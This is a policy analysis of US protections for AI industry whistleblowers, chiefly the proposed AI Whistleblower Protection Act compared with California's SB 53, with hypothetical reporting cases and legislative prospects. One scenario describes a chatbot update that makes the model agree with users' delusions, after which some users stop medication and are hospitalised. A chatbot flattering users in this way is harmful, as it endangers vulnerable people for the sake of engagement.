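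In an October 2026 survey of AI workers by Movchan Agency, 82% of respondents said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

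The survey's wording makes its main figure hard to interpret, because an engineer who once kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim counts the same as one who hid a biological weapons result. "AI workers" is also a much larger group than staff at frontier developers, and an outside agency would struggle to recruit a representative sample of those staff. The survey is reasonable evidence that some people in the industry censor themselves, but not that four in five safety researchers do.

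AIWI found 16 public cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and large technology companies raised concerns anonymously through journalists. Six concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI. In one case, insiders told reporters that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. These practices might violate SB 53 today if the company's safety framework promised more thorough testing.

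AIWI compares the 16 cases with six named whistleblowers and concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure. The comparison is weak because AIWI chose these 22 cases from more than 70, and the named ones unfolded over many years. AIWI also relied on public information and did not contact the companies. Reports to regulators are usually confidential, so a count of news stories cannot show how many insiders prefer the press to an official channel.

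### Why insiders go to the press

Some insiders probably do not know their options. SB 53's protections and the AI Office's whistleblower tool are both recent, and even a lawyer would need time to work out which recipients are safe to disclose to. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because AIWI found that at least half of its six named whistleblowers had legal support, and all six tried internal channels before going outside.

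A better explanation seems to be that insiders doubt anyone will act, particularly on risks that break no law, since few American recipients of a disclosure could stop a dangerous release. When OpenAI employees warned executives about monitoring, the reply was about shipping dates. A colleague who saw this might reasonably conclude that another internal memo would be a waste of time.

Others are trying to change public opinion. Coxon wanted people to know what AI researchers believe about their own work, and reporting to a regulator would not have achieved that. Journalists can also withhold a source's name and publish within days, whereas an agency may take months to decide whether it has jurisdiction.

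Press coverage sometimes gets officials to act as well. In August 2025, a leaked Meta document showed that the company had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies after the document was published, and a Senate investigation began. The insider could have sent the document to any of those attorneys general, and in many states would have had better legal protection for doing so than for leaking it to the press, if they suspected a violation. However, a confidential tip would have been much less certain to get a response from all 44.

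## The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Staff at AI companies would have more reason to use official channels if federal law protected them from retaliation for reporting a danger. The main bill to do this is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored the House version (H.R. 3460). Much of the bill's effect would depend on a few phrases.

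### What workers could report

The bill protects reports about an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation can be either of these:

- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or committed in the course of it
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

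The danger clause would extend federal protection to reports of risks that break no law. It uses the danger standard from the whistleblower law for federal employees and adds dangers to national security. Despite the term "AI violation", the bill would not make it illegal for a company to ignore a danger. It would only bar the company from punishing the person who reported it.

An AI security vulnerability is any lapse in security that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology, by theft or otherwise. The worker does not have to show that a theft is likely or that it would hurt anyone. An engineer who discovered a shared password to a model's weights would qualify. However, the technology must be comparable to the state of the art at the time, so a company could argue that an older model does not count, even if it is dangerous.

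### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Their employer can be any business that pays them for work, with no minimum size or computing power, so the bill would also cover a hospital worker who reports a dangerous diagnostic system. They could report to:

- the "appropriate regulatory official" or the Attorney General
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
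- any member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor, or a colleague whom they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or address the problem

The press and outside safety organisations are not on the list. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) might not be on it either. CAISI tests models but does not regulate them, so an employer could argue that it is not a regulatory agency. A tester who wanted CAISI to see a result would be safer sending it to a member of Congress and asking them to pass it on.

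Workers who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department under the procedure for airline workers, with the same favourable burden of proof as under Sarbanes-Oxley. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, they could take the case to a federal jury. They could win reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force a worker into arbitration first.

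The bill's deadlines could mislead workers. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit as six years from the retaliation or three from discovering the relevant facts, whichever is later, and never more than ten. But that limit applies to the lawsuit, and a worker can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department. The bill sets no separate deadline for the complaint, and the airline law allows just 90 days. A worker who waited a year to complain could lose the right to do either.

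### The test case

The employee in San Francisco would need to reasonably believe that the model creates a substantial and specific danger, and that releasing it unchanged is not an appropriate response. Unlike SB 53, the Act would not require them to show that the model gives "expert-level" help or that an attack could harm more than 50 people. The company could still argue, as it could under the federal contractor statutes, that an attack nobody can predict is not a specific danger.

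The employer would also say that it followed its safety framework, and that a considered decision to release the model counts as a response. Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, because the bill does not define an appropriate response and no other federal whistleblower law uses the phrase. Workers would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, so Gitau and colleagues somewhat overstate the burden when they say workers would have to establish both.

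Timing may be a bigger problem. When the tester first emails the result to a manager, nobody has had a chance to respond, so the email can't report a failure to respond. If the manager fired the tester that afternoon, the company could argue that the email described only a danger. A second email, sent after the managers had decided to go ahead, would be much better protected. This gives employees a reason to wait, when the law ought to encourage early warnings. Gitau and colleagues would fix this by deleting the words about responding and protecting any report of a substantial and specific danger.

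The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, which could matter if the tester's report contains trade secrets. The federal trade secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law, and ignoring a danger would still not violate the law. The company could therefore argue that the disclosure was unlawful and so unprotected by the bill. A court would probably resist a reading that defeated the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to reports of AI violations.

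A contractor in New York would qualify for protection under the bill, even if self-employed. A researcher in London probably would not, because the bill does not mention work abroad. An engineer with a security clearance would gain some protection, because the bill, unlike the contractor statutes, does not exclude intelligence work. The engineer would still have to follow the rules on classified information, and the bill would not stop an agency from revoking their clearance.

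None of the recipients would gain any power over the model, so the company could still release it on schedule.

### A smaller harm

Suppose a data analyst finds that a recent update has made the company's chatbot more likely to agree with users' delusions. In the logs, dozens of people with serious mental illness describe stopping their medication, and several later mention a hospital stay. Managers have seen the figures but will not reverse the update because people now use the chatbot for longer.

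SB 53's danger rule does not cover this kind of harm, and the analyst is probably not a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would apply only if the analyst reasonably suspected a legal violation, such as a breach of the state's rules on companion chatbots.

Under the federal bill, the analyst might have a stronger claim than the biological weapons tester, because the harm has already begun. The analyst can name the product, the update and the people at risk, much as Teresa Chambers could point to accidents on a particular parkway. The company would reply that these users might have become ill anyway, but the analyst needs only a reasonable belief, which a clear change in the logs after the update would support.

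In the table below, the California column combines SB 53 with the state's general whistleblower law.

| Report | California | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tester warns that managers will release the test-case model unchanged | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| Payment engineer gives the same warning | Probably not | Probably protected |
| Self-employed tester gives the same warning | Probably not | Probably protected |
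| Analyst reports that the chatbot is worsening users' mental illness | Only if they suspect a violation | Probably protected |
| Engineer reports weak security around a new model's weights | Depends on the company's framework and the engineer's job | Protected |
| Employee reports that the company broke its framework, with no clear danger | Protected | Probably not |

### What critics would add

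The bill protects employees least when they report that a company broke its framework, because it covers only violations of federal law and the legal duty to follow a framework comes from state law. An employee in California could rely on state law instead, but a colleague in Texas who reported the same breach might have no protection. Gitau and colleagues propose adding violations of state AI laws and naming state regulators as recipients of disclosures. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* proposes covering breaches of a company's own safety protocols, which would help employees in states without such laws.

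Gitau and colleagues also want to protect the staff of outside evaluators, which the bill's existing text would do only in part. An evaluator such as METR could not punish an employee for reporting a developer's failure, because the bill, unlike New York's section 740, does not require the problem to be the employer's own. But the developer could end METR's access or insist on a different evaluator, and the bill would not treat the developer as the employee's employer. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Sayidali and colleagues are also concerned about unpaid academics who test models, since a company can suspend their accounts under its terms of service.

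The bill may also leave a gap for people who report risks as part of their job. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that state laws protect such reports inconsistently, and the federal bill does not mention them. The omission may do little harm, because the Labor Department's appeals board held in Robinson v. Morgan Stanley (2010) that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports made in the course of ordinary duties. Still, a sentence in the bill explicitly covering these reports would save testers from having to argue that they are protected.

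Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. The bill's ban on discrimination "in any other manner" might cover a company that withdraws its sponsorship, but a remedy could come too late. A worker on an H-1B visa has generally had up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave, while the bill makes workers wait 180 days before they can sue. Gitau and colleagues propose letting whistleblowers stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. Workers would have to make a credible case that retaliation had put their visa at risk, but would not have to win the complaint first.

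The remaining proposals mostly concern money and contracts. The bill does not specify whether back pay includes equity, and it would not stop a company from writing an NDA that it could never enforce. Gitau and colleagues propose adding equity to back pay and banning contracts that discourage reports, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does for securities violations. They also propose making deliberate retaliation a crime and fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation (up to $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion). Those penalties would be hard for a company to ignore, but they could also provoke the industry opposition that the bill has mostly avoided. The changes on equity, evaluators and early warnings seem more urgent.

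### Objections from employers

Bullock and Arnold assessed the bill in mid-2025 and saw no substantial pushback from industry. They noted that even sceptics of AI regulation, such as the investor Martin Casado and the commentator Dean Ball, had reacted favourably to whistleblower bills like SB 53. But employers could reasonably object to parts of the proposed Act.

One objection is that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague. Courts have interpreted the phrase for decades, but mostly in cases about government work, so a manager at an AI company could not be sure which of a tester's many warnings qualified. This uncertainty would burden employers less than a vague safety standard would, because the bill would only prohibit them from punishing people for their warnings, not regulate how they build or release models.

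Employers may worry more about leaks. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill protects more people and more kinds of disclosure than SB 53 while safeguarding companies' legitimate interests. Bullock and Arnold similarly point out that the bill protects reports to officials and managers but not to competitors or journalists. This limit works well for trade secrets but less well for dangerous technical detail. A tester could send a model's instructions for making a pathogen to any of 535 members of Congress, many of whose offices have no secure way to handle them. The Constitution also protects members from lawsuits over what they reveal in floor speeches. A tester can usually explain the danger without attaching the instructions, and the bill could require anyone who needs to share them to use a secure channel.

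Some employees who expect to be fired for poor performance will surely also send an alarming email to gain protection. They would still need a reasonable belief in the danger, and the employer could win by showing clearly that it would have dismissed them anyway. The airline procedure also lets the Labor Department award an employer up to $1,000 in legal fees for a frivolous complaint, though this is too little to deter many people. The risk would grow if Congress accepted another of Gitau and colleagues' proposals, to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation. The employer could rebut the presumption, but might settle a weak claim to avoid the expense.

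### An office to receive the reports

The bill names many recipients but does not require any of them to read a report, check it or reply. The SEC has staff who sort tips about securities, and the EU's AI Office has a dedicated channel for reports about AI. The United States has no federal equivalent for AI risks, although LawAI has suggested one modelled on the process for reporting railroad security problems.

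A dedicated office could employ scientists able to judge biological test results. It could also keep dangerous details on a secure system, work to deadlines, and tell workers what it had done with their reports. In Beri and Baker's case studies, doubt that anyone would act was a common deterrent to reporting, and a stronger right to sue over retaliation would not address that doubt.

The office's files would be an obvious target for spies, and it might receive too few serious reports to keep expert staff busy. Its leaders could suppress a report that embarrassed the President or a favoured company. Congress should therefore remain an alternative recipient, with better arrangements for handling sensitive material. The office would also need power to demand test results and to alert someone who could delay a release.

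Three other proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator that could do this. Each would place the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. A tester could then report a worrying result to an official on site, who would probably count as a permitted recipient if the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had also passed.

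It is less clear whether any of the three proposals would protect the tester's job. Section 113 of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would have barred retaliation against whistleblowers. DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that the draft could also have overridden state laws on frontier developers. In July 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced the draft's core rules on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, apparently without the whistleblower section. Trahan has since revised the bill. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), used the same threshold for catastrophic risk as SB 53, so a whistleblower clause based on that definition would not protect the analyst who reported the chatbot.

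Hashim and colleagues do not mention whistleblowers in their comparison of the three bills. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces the SAFE AI Act, does not mention them either. This is only weak evidence that the bills lack whistleblower protections, since a summary can easily leave out an employment clause.

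### Status and prospects

The U.S. Senate referred the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The House version went to the Education and Workforce Committee, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, showed no further action on the Senate bill by June 2026, and only one of the Senate committee's 23 members had signed on. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. There is no sign that the amendment or the original bill has since become law.

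The amendment and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress but will still need President Trump's signature, which makes the bill's Republican sponsors valuable. The bill also requires no new agency and imposes no technical rules on companies.

The main risk is that Congress will neglect the bill. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, and none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026). Even supporters have other priorities. The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill in 2025 (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). But in September 2026, the organization and other groups sent senators a list of minimum demands for AI legislation that left out whistleblower protections. Their letter mentioned them only as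 another measure that deserved attention (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

The protections therefore seem more likely to pass as part of a larger AI or defence bill than alone. If negotiators on such a bill kept the protection for reports of violations but dropped the danger clause, they could still say they had protected AI whistleblowers, but the tester in the test case would gain nothing.
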